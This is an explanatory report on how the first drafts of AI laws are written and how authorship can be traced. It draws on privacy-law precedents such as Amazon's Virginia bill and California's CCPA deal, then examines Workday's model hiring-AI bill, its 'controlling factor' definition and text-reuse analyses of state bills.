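# Who Writes the First Drafts of AI Laws, and How Authorship Shapes Them

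## How a bill gets its text and how its authors can be traced

AI laws set duties for the companies and public bodies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Legislators introduce, amend and vote on these laws, but someone else often writes the first draft. European Commission officials drafted the European Union's AI Act. A commission of jurists drafted Brazil's bill, and safety nonprofits helped write California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Workday, which sells software for managing employees, brought a model bill to state legislators. A model bill is a ready-made text that an outside group offers in several places for legislators to introduce as their own. Outside drafting is much older than AI and is generally legal. It matters for AI laws because whoever chooses a law's definitions largely decides which companies it covers.

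### From idea to formal text

Anyone in California may suggest a law, but only a legislator can introduce one. At the state capitol, that legislator is called the bill's author, and an outside organisation that proposed the bill or helped to write it is called the sponsor. (In Congress, the sponsor is the member who introduces the bill.) The author sends an idea, or a sponsor's draft, to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn it into formal bill text. California Globe explains that the legislature will not process a bill or an amendment in any other form, so these lawyers do the formal drafting whoever wrote the first version, and they may adjust the wording to fit existing law. In the busiest weeks, according to Capitol Weekly, a drafter may have less than a day to check a bill's purpose, cross-references and ambiguities. KQED reported in *Details Hidden on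 Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups* that the same lawyers also draft bills unofficially for powerful interest groups, at taxpayers' expense.

The bill then passes through a policy committee, a fiscal committee and a floor vote in one house, and through the same stages in the other. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes before the governor signs or vetoes the bill. Legislators can change the wording at any of these stages, and sometimes an author replaces the whole text in the last days of a session.

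In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) examined California's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40% of the bills introduced, and more than 60% of those that became law, had an outside sponsor. Rosenhall's 2013 Sacramento Bee investigation, *Interest groups often write legislation*, reported a lower figure of 27% of about 4,800 bills in the 2011–12 session. Unions and liberal public-interest groups were the most common sponsors, and local governments, state agencies and trade associations were also frequent sponsors. Sponsors' lobbyists worked almost as extra staff, drafting language, doing research and finding witnesses for hearings. They often had a draft ready before any legislator had agreed to carry it.

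In Congress, the work starts with a member's own staff or with committee staff, who tend to know the subject better. Each house has its own Office of the Legislative Counsel. The U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress* requires the House office to stay impartial on policy and, at a member's request, to prepare drafts or advise on drafts written by others. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel says on its website that it does not serve the public directly, so a company or nonprofit that has drafted a text needs a member to submit it to the office. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, notes that no rule requires House bills to go through the office.

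Shobe (2014), a legal scholar who had briefly interned in the House office, gives the best account of what happens to a lobbyist's draft. He interviewed seven insiders: committee staff, House drafting lawyers and lawyers from the Congressional Research Service. The drafting lawyers told him that lobbyists, and big law firms above all, had become much more likely to bring a complete bill or amendment. Committee staff said they treated these drafts as a starting point and almost always passed them on to legislative counsel. Counsel would discuss a draft with the lobbyist only when a member's aide was in the room. Lobbyists, in their experience, knew what they wanted but did not always know how to put it into statutory language. The interviewees thought that lobbyists did more good than harm, but this is a limited endorsement because so few people were interviewed, all of them insiders, and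 they were judging whether lobbyists make statutes clearer, which does not rule out that a statute serves its drafter.

Federal agencies also supply bill text. Sometimes an agency writes the bill it will later administer. More often, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, congressional staff send the agency a draft and ask for "technical assistance". The agency can respond with a phone call, a marked-up text or a complete draft written to the requester's specifications. It needs clearance from the White House budget office for its own proposals but not for technical assistance, although ACUS concedes that the line between technical and substantive help is not always obvious. *Reading the TA leaves* (Patarino, Apter and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on accounts from people involved, that an answer usually takes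 three weeks to three months. Most agencies will not tell anyone but the requester that they provided assistance.

In the European Union, only the European Commission, its executive, may propose a law in most fields. Officials in one of the Commission's departments write the text, usually after a public consultation and a study of the likely effects. Other departments comment, and the commissioners then adopt the proposal together. Companies, campaigners and academics can answer the consultation or sit on expert groups, but no individual member of the European Parliament can introduce a bill that an outsider has written. Outsiders have more opportunity to influence the wording once the proposal reaches the Parliament, where a lead member, the rapporteur, drafts a report proposing amendments, other members table their own, and lobbyists offer wording to all of them. Meanwhile, officials from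 the national governments rework the proposal in the Council, which represents the member states. Negotiators for the three institutions settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues, and specialist lawyers tidy up the text in every official language.

### Why legislators accept outside drafts

Legislators borrow text mostly because they lack staff and time. According to Patarino and colleagues, Congress and its support offices have roughly 1/120th of the executive branch's staff, and aides in members' personal offices stay three years on average. Many states have far less. South Dakota's legislators sit for at most 40 days a year with about 60 staff, The Economist (2026) reported. Few aides anywhere know how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model, or what an audit of hiring software should test. Hertel-Fernandez, in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, argues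 from the record of one pro-business group that legislators rely on such texts when they are short of time and resources, and more so when they already sympathise with business. Kroeger's California data fit the point about time and resources, since legislators there carry fewer group-written bills as they gain experience. Language models now offer another way to save time, but congressional lawyers find that repairing the bills staffers produce with Claude and ChatGPT takes longer than drafting them, according to Stan (2026) in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*.

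Two ideas from political science suggest different interpretations of this free help. The first is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules that govern it away from the public interest and towards its own. To establish capture, one must show that a company influenced the draft, that the rule moved in the company's favour, and that the public lost by it. A company that writes a sensible definition into a bill has influenced the law, but that alone is not capture.

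Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if lobbying were a way to buy votes or change minds. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) propose that lobbyists give these allies labour and information, which they call a legislative subsidy. A legislator may care about five issues but have only enough staff for two. A finished draft, with a fact sheet and a list of witnesses, lets her take on a third without changing her opinions. The theory applies equally to a chamber of commerce and a safety nonprofit. One concern is that the causes that receive such help are the ones whose supporters can pay for lawyers.

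### How one clause decides whom a law covers

Here is an invented clause: "A covered developer shall publish a safety plan. A covered developer is a company that has itself used more than 10^25 computing operations to train an AI model." The operations are the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs during training, and lawmakers use their number as a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. The example uses four invented companies and two small edits to the clause, the second made on top of the first.

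| Company | Operations used in training | Yearly revenue | Covered by the first draft? | Threshold raised to 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million also required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $90 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cedar | 4 × 10^25 | $3 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Dogwood | 10^23, to adapt Alder's model | $8 billion | No | No | No |

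All three versions state the duty to publish a safety plan in the same way, and a newspaper could describe them in the same words. But one changed digit exempts Cedar, and a short phrase about revenue exempts Birch, whose model took nearly as much computing as Alder's. The word "itself" exempts Dogwood in every version. If the drafter had written "trained or adapted a model that took more than 10^25 operations", the bill would have covered Dogwood from the start.

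The same clause can show four ways of influencing a law. The first is to write the first draft. If a nonprofit wrote the clause and chose computing power as the measure, everyone who comes later will probably argue about the number and keep the measure. The second is to supply a clause, as when an association of start-ups gives a friendly legislator the phrase about revenue and has no stake in the rest. The third is to demand an amendment. Cedar's lobbyists bring no text, but they tell the author that their company will drop its opposition if the threshold goes up, and legislative counsel types the new figure. The fourth is to make a threat. If the governor's staff hint at a veto, or a campaign fund announces that it will spend money against members who vote yes, the author may cut half the bill to save the rest, even though neither proposed any wording. Such a threat can outweigh the other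 three methods, and it is the hardest to see afterwards, particularly when the author gives way before anyone has made it aloud. An actual veto is easier to trace because it leaves a record, as when the governor rejected SB 1047 and the same legislator returned with SB 53. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) called the new bill a narrower approach focused on transparency.

### What counts as evidence of authorship

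California's official bill analyses often name a bill's sponsors. The one for SB 53 lists three outside groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. A listing is good evidence that a group backed a bill, but it doesn't reliably show who wrote which words. Rosenhall found that no rule required anyone to disclose a sponsor and that committees did so inconsistently. One state senator told her that politicians sometimes look for sponsors after writing a bill, to improve its chances, and that he had asked the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to sign on to one of his. A listed sponsor may also be a front. In the late 1980s, FBI agents ran a sting in the California legislature using invented companies, and the official analyses of their two bills listed those companies as sponsors. Most other states do not ask legislators who wrote their bills.

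When the official record doesn't show who wrote a bill, researchers can look for text reuse, or passages shared with bills from other states. They can also compare successive versions of the bill to see when a phrase was added or removed. Rosenhall described a California bill on biosimilars, which are close substitutes for complex injected drugs. The senator who introduced it said that he did not take sponsored bills and that legislative counsel had written this one. Several key paragraphs were almost identical to passages in bills from Indiana, North Dakota and Virginia, where lawmakers had told the New York Times that the drug companies Genentech and Amgen brought them the text. The California senator attributed the similarity to a wish for consistent health policy. The two accounts could both be true, since counsel may well have worked from the other states' bills. Everyone Shobe interviewed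 about drafting agreed that almost nobody writes a bill from scratch; drafters search earlier bills and borrow their structure and definitions. Shared wording therefore shows that two texts are related, but researchers need dates to establish which came first and further evidence to establish who passed the text on.

A leaked draft can prove that a group had written a text by a certain date. In 2013, the public record for a California bill on internet poker held five sentences, a placeholder known in the capitol as a spot bill. Meanwhile, an association of tribes that run casinos was circulating a 53-page working draft of the same bill among its members. To establish whether the legislature used such a draft, one has to compare it with the bill.

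Public-records requests sometimes turn up emails about a bill's drafting, but they often fail to get records from the offices where bills are drafted. The US Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies but not to Congress. Attorney-client confidentiality covers communications between House members and their drafting lawyers. California's legislative counsel cannot reveal a client's request to outsiders unless the client consents or the matter is already public, according to the California State Assembly. The EU's access rules do cover the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, with exceptions. Lobbying filings are easier to get, and they can show that a company paid people to work on a bill, though seldom which words those people asked for.

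The remaining evidence is what participants say, and how far to trust it depends on what the speaker stands to gain. A nonprofit that claims credit for a law may be trying to impress its donors, and a legislator who denies having had help is protecting a reputation for independence. Statements against the speaker's interest are more credible. In *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, KQED reports that Ken Cooley, a California assemblyman carrying a bill to make the state's climate law friendlier to business, readily said that he had not written it and was no energy expert. His statement is believable, but it does not identify who wrote the bill.

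## Earlier technology laws: privacy bills written by companies, campaigners and officials

Privacy law is the closest precedent for AI law. Many of the same companies lobbied on it, some of the same legislators carried the bills, and enough years have passed to see which clauses lasted. Virginia state senator David Marsden confirmed to Reuters that Amazon had drafted the consumer privacy bill he introduced in 2021, and he named Meade Spotts as the lobbyist who gave him the text.

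### Virginia: Amazon's draft

Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) drew on hundreds of internal Amazon documents and on interviews with more than 70 people involved in bills the company had targeted. A former employee told the reporters that Amazon had begun to put less effort into defeating bills and more into drafting favourable ones for friendly legislatures. Marsden, a business-friendly Democrat, had already sponsored one bill drafted by Amazon, which let small automated vehicles take packages from delivery trucks to people's homes. It passed easily, and Marsden guessed that this was why the company came back to him.

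Amazon also referred Marsden to Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, as a neutral adviser, and at a hearing he called her his "phone-a-friend". Amazon had budgeted $100,000 for the forum in 2018, and Marsden knew that the company was a funder. Gray said that the forum works independently and has more than 200 donors. Consumer advocates heard about the bill only shortly before it passed, according to Leonard Bennett, a Virginia lawyer on an advisory board of the National Consumer Law Center.

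Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020, but nothing in Reuters' account shows that the money changed Marsden's mind. He already liked the company, and he accepted a finished bill and a witness ready to testify, much as Hall and Deardorff's theory of legislative subsidy would predict. To call this capture, one would also have to show that the public was worse off. That depends mostly on whether one compares the law with what consumers had before, which Marsden said was nothing, or with the stronger law that Virginia might have passed instead, as his critics did.

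Amazon also had an earlier text to work from, a privacy bill based on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that Washington State's legislature considered in 2019. *Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2026), written for the campaign group Issue One, treats that bill as the groundwork for Virginia's. Microsoft's president telephoned legislators to win support for it, and Ryan Harkins, one of the company's policy directors, annotated the final draft and crossed out sections. The bill failed that April, but later bills kept its structure, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) still calls the common template the "Washington Privacy Act framework". Critics call it the Virginia model, which probably overstates Amazon's part in writing it.

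### The clauses that spread

Under the Virginia model, a company may generally collect and use a person's data unless that person opts out. The law suited industry mainly because of one short section on enforcement, Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-584. Enforcement; civil penalty; expenses* (2021). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and nobody else can use it or any other law to sue over a violation. Before acting, the attorney general must give the company 30 days' written notice. If the company fixes the violation in that time and promises in writing not to repeat it, the attorney general takes no further action.

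Suppose that for two years a retailer ignores customers' requests to stop selling their data. The customers cannot sue. If the attorney general's staff notice, they write to the retailer, which has a month to start honouring the requests and sign the promise. If it does both, it pays no penalty for the two years. The penalty of up to $7,500 per violation applies only if the retailer is still ignoring requests after the month or breaks the promise. Its legal risk therefore depends heavily on how many investigators the attorney general employs. Amazon said it opposed private lawsuits because state officials should handle such complaints.

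Lobbyists helped these clauses spread from state to state. In Connecticut, Senate majority leader Bob Duff introduced a bill with a private right to sue in 2020, and lobbyists filled the hearing room. A revised version failed in 2021. The next year a colleague, James Maroney, passed a weaker bill. He acknowledged compromising on its wording after talks with Andrew Kingman, who represents the State Privacy and Security Coalition, a group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Zeng and colleagues report that Consumer Reports backed the bill only to prevent something worse. In Utah, also in 2022, another coalition lobbyist worked on the final text and told a committee that he hoped other states, and eventually Congress, would adopt it.

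The Record found that lobbyists offered the Connecticut and Delaware versions of the template to Democratic states and the weaker Utah and Virginia versions to Republican ones. In 2023, Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican senator in Montana, wanted Connecticut's model for his state. Kingman praised the draft at a hearing but privately urged him to abandon it. According to *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, Zolnikov then discovered that lobbyists were accepting the same model in Maryland, and he resisted most of their changes. Issue One and EPIC both campaign for stricter laws, so their word "playbook" is an interpretation, but the facts come largely from lobbying filings, recorded hearings and legislators speaking on the record.

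By 29 June 2026, 23 states had comprehensive privacy laws, according to LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators*. *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says the year's four new laws, in Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont, generally follow Virginia's approach. But legislators have kept adding to this template. Vermont's law, among the broadest in the country, covers data about health and brain activity and lets people question some automated decisions about them. Virginia itself has banned the sale of precise location data.

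The bar on private lawsuits has been much harder to remove. In 2024 Vermont's governor vetoed a bill that included a limited right to sue. The state's 2026 law leaves enforcement to the attorney general and, until mid-2029, allows 60 days to cure a violation. Legislators did warn in the law that they will consider a right to sue if the attorney general doesn't get enough money to enforce it. In June 2026 a Massachusetts bill proposed to let individuals sue, which no other state had done in a comprehensive privacy law, according to Bloomberg Government's *California No Longer Standard-Setter on Privacy* (2026). California comes closest, with a narrow right to sue over data breaches, but its law came about in a very different way.

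### California: a draft with its own route into law

California's legislators let a privacy bill stall in 2017 under pressure from technology companies. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer who had become worried about privacy after talking to a Google engineer, then turned to the state's initiative process, which lets anyone who gathers enough signatures put a proposed law directly to voters. He filed his initiative that September and spent $3.2 million getting it onto the November 2018 ballot, according to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*; KPBS (2018) put the figure at nearly $3.5 million. The initiative would have let people learn what information companies collected about them and stop its sale, and it would have widened companies' liability for data breaches.

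Technology companies put up $1 million to fight the initiative, then decided they would rather not campaign publicly against privacy. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed an acceptable law. Much of the remaining pressure for a deal came from the deadline. Manatt's *CA Legislative Compromise to Sweeping Data Privacy Ballot Initiative* (2018) explained that he controlled the initiative only until the secretary of state certified it for the ballot on 28 June, and that any bill had to be public for 72 hours before a vote. The legislature passed the bill, AB 375, on the last possible day. The Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018) reported that the governor signed it less than two hours after it cleared the Assembly. Mactaggart's side then withdrew the initiative.

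Each side gave something up. Californians gained rights to see their data, have it deleted and stop its sale. The companies won limits on lawsuits. Consumers could sue only over certain data breaches, for up to $750 each, though that could still total $750 million for a breach affecting a million customers. Mactaggart conceded that the law was less far-reaching than his initiative but called it more than good enough, according to Fox and Hounds Daily's *Major Online Privacy Bill Becomes Law After Whirlwind Week* (2018). He also accepted a law that would be easier to change. California's legislature can amend an ordinary statute itself, but it usually needs voters' approval to change a law they passed. Legislators soon published a first round of amendments, and IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature* notes that Mactaggart and his two partners had expected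 this when they made the deal.

In internal papers from 2018, Amazon's policy staff wrote that they strongly preferred no regulation, and that if some became inevitable they would seek amendments to narrow it as far as possible. After the California bill passed, the company admitted in a strategy document that the trend it represented had caught them by surprise. Less than three years after reacting to someone else's text in California, Amazon brought its own to Virginia.

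Mactaggart's draft changed the negotiations because it could become law without any legislator's support. A rival bill without that route may achieve nothing. In Maine's 2023–24 session, Representative Maggie O'Neil proposed strict limits on data collection and a private right to sue, while Senator Lisa Keim offered a bill modelled on the Virginia and Connecticut laws, which lobbyists for Meta and the cable company Charter had helped her draft. O'Neil's bill generated 256 lobbying reports, more than any other bill that session, including the state budget. Neither bill passed. Zeng and colleagues see a deliberate tactic of flooding a legislature with alternatives. They may be right, but the companies' preferred bill also failed, so the outcome is equally consistent with each side being able to block the other. Deadlock harmed the companies less, because without a new law they could carry on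 as before.

### Counting copied text

In all these cases someone said who had written what. Two other projects tried to find out by comparing texts. The first concerned the GDPR. European Commission officials had drafted it, and members of the European Parliament then proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law* recounts how the privacy campaigner Max Schrems noticed in February 2013 that dozens of these amendments matched papers from Amazon, eBay and other lobbies word for word. A website called LobbyPlag set the lobbying papers beside the amendments so that anyone could check.

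The Daily Dot reported an early count of 64 instances of identical text. One of the lobbying papers, from the US Chamber of Commerce, recommended lower fines. Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation* gives LobbyPlag's figures for three British members: 25.45% of Malcolm Harbour's amendments had lobby content, as did 23.64% of Sajjad Karim's and 22.73% of Giles Chichester's. Harbour answered that he had consulted extensively. Marco Maas, who set up LobbyPlag, told The Independent that one German member did not know where his own wording came from. Rivals complained that privacy-minded members copied too, and one of those members replied that industry sent hundreds of submissions and non-profit groups far fewer.

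LobbyPlag could measure only what lobbyists got members to propose, not what became law. The Parliament can reject a member's amendment, and the finished GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, twice the ceiling in the Commission's draft. Hildén's *Lobby In/Policy Out?* (2021) compared successive versions of the regulation with lobbyists' position papers and found that interest groups had been the first to introduce some of its key concepts. This method detects influence that LobbyPlag's text search would miss, because a concept can survive rewording.

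The American project, "Copy, Paste, Legislate" (2019), was far larger. USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity examined nearly a million bills, almost all from between 2010 and October 2018. A dozen reporters first compiled a list of more than 2,100 model bills from interest groups' websites, news coverage and interviews. Software then reduced every word to its root, so that "walked" and "walking" counted as the same word, and looked for strings of six or more words that a bill shared with a model bill on the same subject. Each match received a score out of 100, based on the longest shared string and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more.

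At least 10,000 bills met that standard, and more than 2,100 of them became law. More than 4,000 benefited industry, including over 80 that limited the public's ability to sue companies. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors, half of whom knew they had carried a model bill. Twenty said they didn't know where their bill came from or claimed to have written at least part of it. The bill counts are probably too low. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills had borrowed less of a model's text, and the software could not detect borrowed ideas that had been reworded. It also needed a copy of the model, and many groups keep theirs private. Such a search would probably miss a draft that a lobbyist hands to one senator, as Spotts did in Virginia.

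### What the privacy fights predict for AI laws

If AI laws follow the same course as privacy laws, outside authors will fight hardest over who can enforce a law and whom it covers. In state after state, companies conceded rights to consumers but kept enforcement with the attorney general alone. In testimony against O'Neil's bill in Maine, retailers and car dealers opposed the right to sue, arguing that suits without proof of harm would bring excessive litigation. Microsoft and the advertisers asked for clearer definitions of the data covered, and insurers and bankers wanted exemptions because federal laws already applied to them. An AI bill that covers hiring, lending and medicine is likely to face all of these groups at once. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* shows early signs of this pattern. It describes AI bills with no right to sue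 and no independent audits, and a multistate group of legislators through which Maroney carried his approach to privacy law into AI.

California's experience suggests that a rival draft will matter only if the other side believes it could become law without their consent, and dislikes that prospect more than the compromise on offer. A deadline also helps, as does having one person who can withdraw the draft. Mactaggart had all of these advantages. Duff had a bill and a senior position in his chamber, but he lost. A safety group or union with a strict AI bill is in Duff's position unless it also has a ballot measure or some other way past a hostile legislature or governor.

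Companies have another reason to draft early, because state laws can help persuade Congress to act. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, promoted a model bill on access to experimental medicines that passed in 41 states before Congress adopted a version. Its chief executive said that so many states were hard for the federal government to ignore. OpenAI's head of global affairs calls a similar plan to win matching AI laws state by state "reverse federalism", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*. State privacy laws had not yet led Congress to pass a comprehensive law by spring 2026, though it had just received a new proposal, the SECURE Data Act, according to Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline a Busy Spring for Privacy Legislation* (2026).

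## Workday's model bill and Colorado's AI Act

Amazon gave its privacy bill to one state senator. Workday, whose software helps employers sort job applicants and manage staff, offered its AI bill much more widely. The bill covered automated decision tools, software that makes or helps make decisions about people. Workday had marked the draft confidential, but many state legislators and their aides apparently had it by March 2024, when The Record reported on a copy.

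### Similar wording in six states

The Record found six bills with language close to central parts of the draft. It dated the New York and Washington bills to 8 January 2024, and the Connecticut, Rhode Island, Illinois and California bills to between 7 and 15 February. But LegiScan's *NY S05641* (2023) shows that the first version of New York's bill dates from March 2023 and that the 8 January version was an amended one.

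The evidence that Workday supplied the wording is much stronger in some states than in others. In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney said that the company's executives had sent him the model bill and that he had considered its ideas. In Washington, Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release announcing her bill, AB 2930, quoted Workday's lobbyist Chandler Morse, who was pleased that the company had contributed to it. Yet the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2930* (2024), calls the bill "author-sponsored", which implies that no outside group was behind it. Bauer-Kahan chaired that committee. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Rhode Island or Illinois, and legislators there may have copied from other states' bills.

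Workday had its own reasons for wanting a law, and for wanting the same one in every state. More than half of the Fortune 500 use its software, and large employers hire in many states. Morse told Maryland legislators in October 2023 that states should settle on a common model, and that he was in active discussions in at least five state capitals. Workday was also defending a class action brought by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The company says the case has no merit. Another Workday lobbyist told Washington legislators that most of them had not run for office thinking about AI as often as his company did. He was probably right, and his remark fits the theory of lobbying as legislative subsidy.

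### The "controlling factor" clause in one hiring decision

Critics objected most to a definition in Workday's template, under which the law would cover only tools developed and marketed, or modified, to be "the controlling factor" in an important decision. The line appeared with slight changes in at least six states' bills. New York State Senate's *S. 5641--A* (2023) shows how narrow this is by defining a controlling factor as one "weighted more than all other factors combined".

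Suppose a retailer scores job applicants out of 100, with up to 45 points from software that reads their applications, 35 from an interview and 20 from references. The software counts for more than either the interview or the references, but for less than the two combined, so it is not the controlling factor. The retailer doesn't have to tell applicants that it uses the software or assess it for bias. If the retailer moved ten points from the interview to the software, the software would count for 55 and the bill could apply.

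The official weights can also understate how much the software matters. Suppose interviewers and referees are polite, so nearly everyone gets 25 to 30 points for the interview and 15 to 18 for references. Asha gets 30 and 18, but only 20 from the software, for a total of 68. Ben gets 25 and 15, but 40 from the software, for a total of 80. Ben gets the job, although every person involved preferred Asha. The software has in effect made the decision, but the law still doesn't cover the software.

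Other tools fall outside the bill because of how their makers sell them. A recruiter might paste applications into a general chatbot and follow its ranking exactly. Nobody developed and marketed that chatbot specifically to control hiring decisions, so the bill probably wouldn't cover it. The same may be true of ranking software advertised as an aid to human judgement, even if recruiters approve every recommendation. The clearest example of a covered tool is one sold to reject every applicant below a certain score. But the New York bill counts only decisions to "hire, promote, or terminate", and an employer might argue that screening someone out before the interview is none of these.

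New York City's Local Law 144, on bias audits of hiring software, already had a similar gap. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law applies only when the software plays the predominant role. Employers can avoid it by giving that role to human managers. The state bill might have weakened even this law, because complying with the bill would have counted as complying with any local rule on assessments or audits. An employer could then apparently have replaced the city's audit with its own assessment.

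### No audits and no right to sue

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told The Record that the definition was a loophole that "swallows the entire law". He and other critics argued that, without independent audits, no company would admit that software controlled its hiring. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, added that an employer that denied this would not have to tell workers the tool existed.

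The bills required impact assessments instead of audits, so the company that makes or uses a tool would examine the risks itself. They also gave workers no right to sue under the new rules. That left enforcement to state officials, who the critics thought lacked the staff and often the expertise. CDT (2024) went further and urged legislators to reject bills with weak audit or assessment rules. It thought strong disclosure rules, along with existing remedies in discrimination law, would address many of the main risks.

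Workday replied that the law should distinguish between decisions that AI controls and those in which an informed person uses its suggestions and remains accountable for the result. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool". In a policy paper, Workday (2023) noted that the GDPR and several state privacy laws already required them, so many companies knew how to do them. In slides for state legislators, Workday also stressed that the employers who use a tool, not its developer, make the consequential decisions. This is a fair description of most hiring, but it also serves Workday's interests, because a rejected applicant is suing the company.

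Workday's distinction is reasonable, since a law covering every spreadsheet in a personnel office would be unworkable. But the draft set the threshold very high and let employers judge for themselves whether they had crossed it. A person can take part in a decision and still do little more than approve a ranking.

In April 2024, Bauer-Kahan lowered the threshold by replacing "controlling factor" with "substantial factor" throughout AB 2930. Software worth 45 points out of 100 would almost certainly be a substantial factor. A coalition that included the union SEIU California and the campaign groups TechEquity and Oakland Privacy had offered to support the bill if she amended it, and had asked her to make sure that companies couldn't escape it by having a human rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. Her previous bill, AB 331, had let individuals sue, and it had died in the Assembly's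 Appropriations Committee in 2023. AB 2930 left enforcement to public officials. Her amendments let the state's Civil Rights Department sue companies, and banned developers from supplying discriminatory tools.

Workday later moved from endorsing AB 2930 to "support if amended", according to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*. Morse blamed amendments and said the company was disappointed. The new threshold may have been the reason, but the April changes alone contained several things a software maker might dislike. Most business lobbies had never wanted the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and a long list of trade associations opposed it, and the associations complained that even "controlling factor" needed clarifying or narrowing. Workday's preferred law was weak by the standards of unions and consumer groups, but it went further than most other companies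 wanted.

### Searching 1,804 bills for borrowed sentences

The Record compared bills with Workday's draft by reading them, and a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University later did so by computer. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) started with bills introduced in Congress and the states between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The team kept those that used terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "facial recognition" more than in passing, and dropped budget bills and Puerto Rico's bills, which are mostly in Spanish. This left 240 federal and 1,564 state bills. They shortened the 245 longest to the passages around the search terms.

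They then compared these 1,804 bills with Workday's model bill and two others. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights group, had published its Online Civil Rights Act in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators together with companies, had finalised its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024.

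Software split every text into sentences and ignored those with fewer than ten words. It then scored how similar each remaining sentence of a model bill was to the text of each real bill, based on how many characters one would have to insert or delete to turn one sentence into the other. A score of at least 80% counted as a match. The researchers classed a bill as "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match in it.

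Part of the controlling-factor definition shows how the scoring works, if one treats it as a whole sentence. In The Record's quotation the words are "specifically modified to be the controlling factor in making a consequential decision", which is 85 characters. New York's bill adds a comma after "be" and the word "employment" before "decision", for a total of 97. The difference is 12 characters, including a space, and the two versions together have 182:

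similarity = 1 − 12/182 ≈ 93%

This is well above 80%, so the two would match. (The researchers used a variant that looks for the stretch of the longer text most like the shorter one, which gives a similar result here.) Now replace "the controlling factor" in the original with "a substantial factor", which is roughly what Bauer-Kahan did. That takes 20 insertions and deletions, and the two versions together have 168 characters:

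similarity = 1 − 20/168 ≈ 88%

The sentences still match, although the edit brings the retailer's software within the law.

Pham and colleagues counted these highly similar bills:

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All nine bills that resembled Workday's were state bills, while the Lawyers' Committee's model was also used in Congress. Its closest match, a 2024 Senate bill called the AI Civil Rights Act, followed it almost sentence by sentence but left out its part on data security. Civil rights groups also supply model bills, and by this count theirs had more imitators than Workday's. The ACLU has a stake in this comparison because it endorsed the Senate bill and one of its lawyers had criticised Workday's model. But the team published its thresholds, so others can check the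 count.

Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and campaigning may partly explain why bills like Workday's became rarer in 2025. That is possible, but the count only fell from five bills to one, and the 2025 figure covers less than four months. The counts also don't measure the three models' influence evenly, since ten sentences are a smaller share of a long model than of a short one.

The computer search mostly confirmed The Record's findings and added a similar bill in a seventh state, Oklahoma's HB 3835. Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the threshold, even though The Record had found key language in it that matched Workday's almost word for word. Both results can be right, because a bill may copy a model's most important definition and still share fewer than ten sentences with it. The two teams may also have compared different texts, since The Record looked at SB 2 in early 2024,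 when Maroney was still revising it, while Pham and colleagues used only the most recent version of each bill.

A match cannot show who copied from whom. Three of the bills that resemble Workday's template are from 2023, before The Record made it public. Workday may have been sharing its draft privately by then, or it may have built the draft partly from those bills, and the researchers say they cannot tell which. The same doubt applies to the model that the Lawyers' Committee published in December 2023, since four bills from that year resemble it.

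### How Colorado got its 2024 act

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, is not among the nine bills that matched Workday's model bill. But *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), from the union Communications Workers of America (CWA), counts Colorado among at least 11 states with "Workday Bills" and also lists the state's act as an example of pro-worker legislation. The way the act's text reached Colorado may explain both labels.

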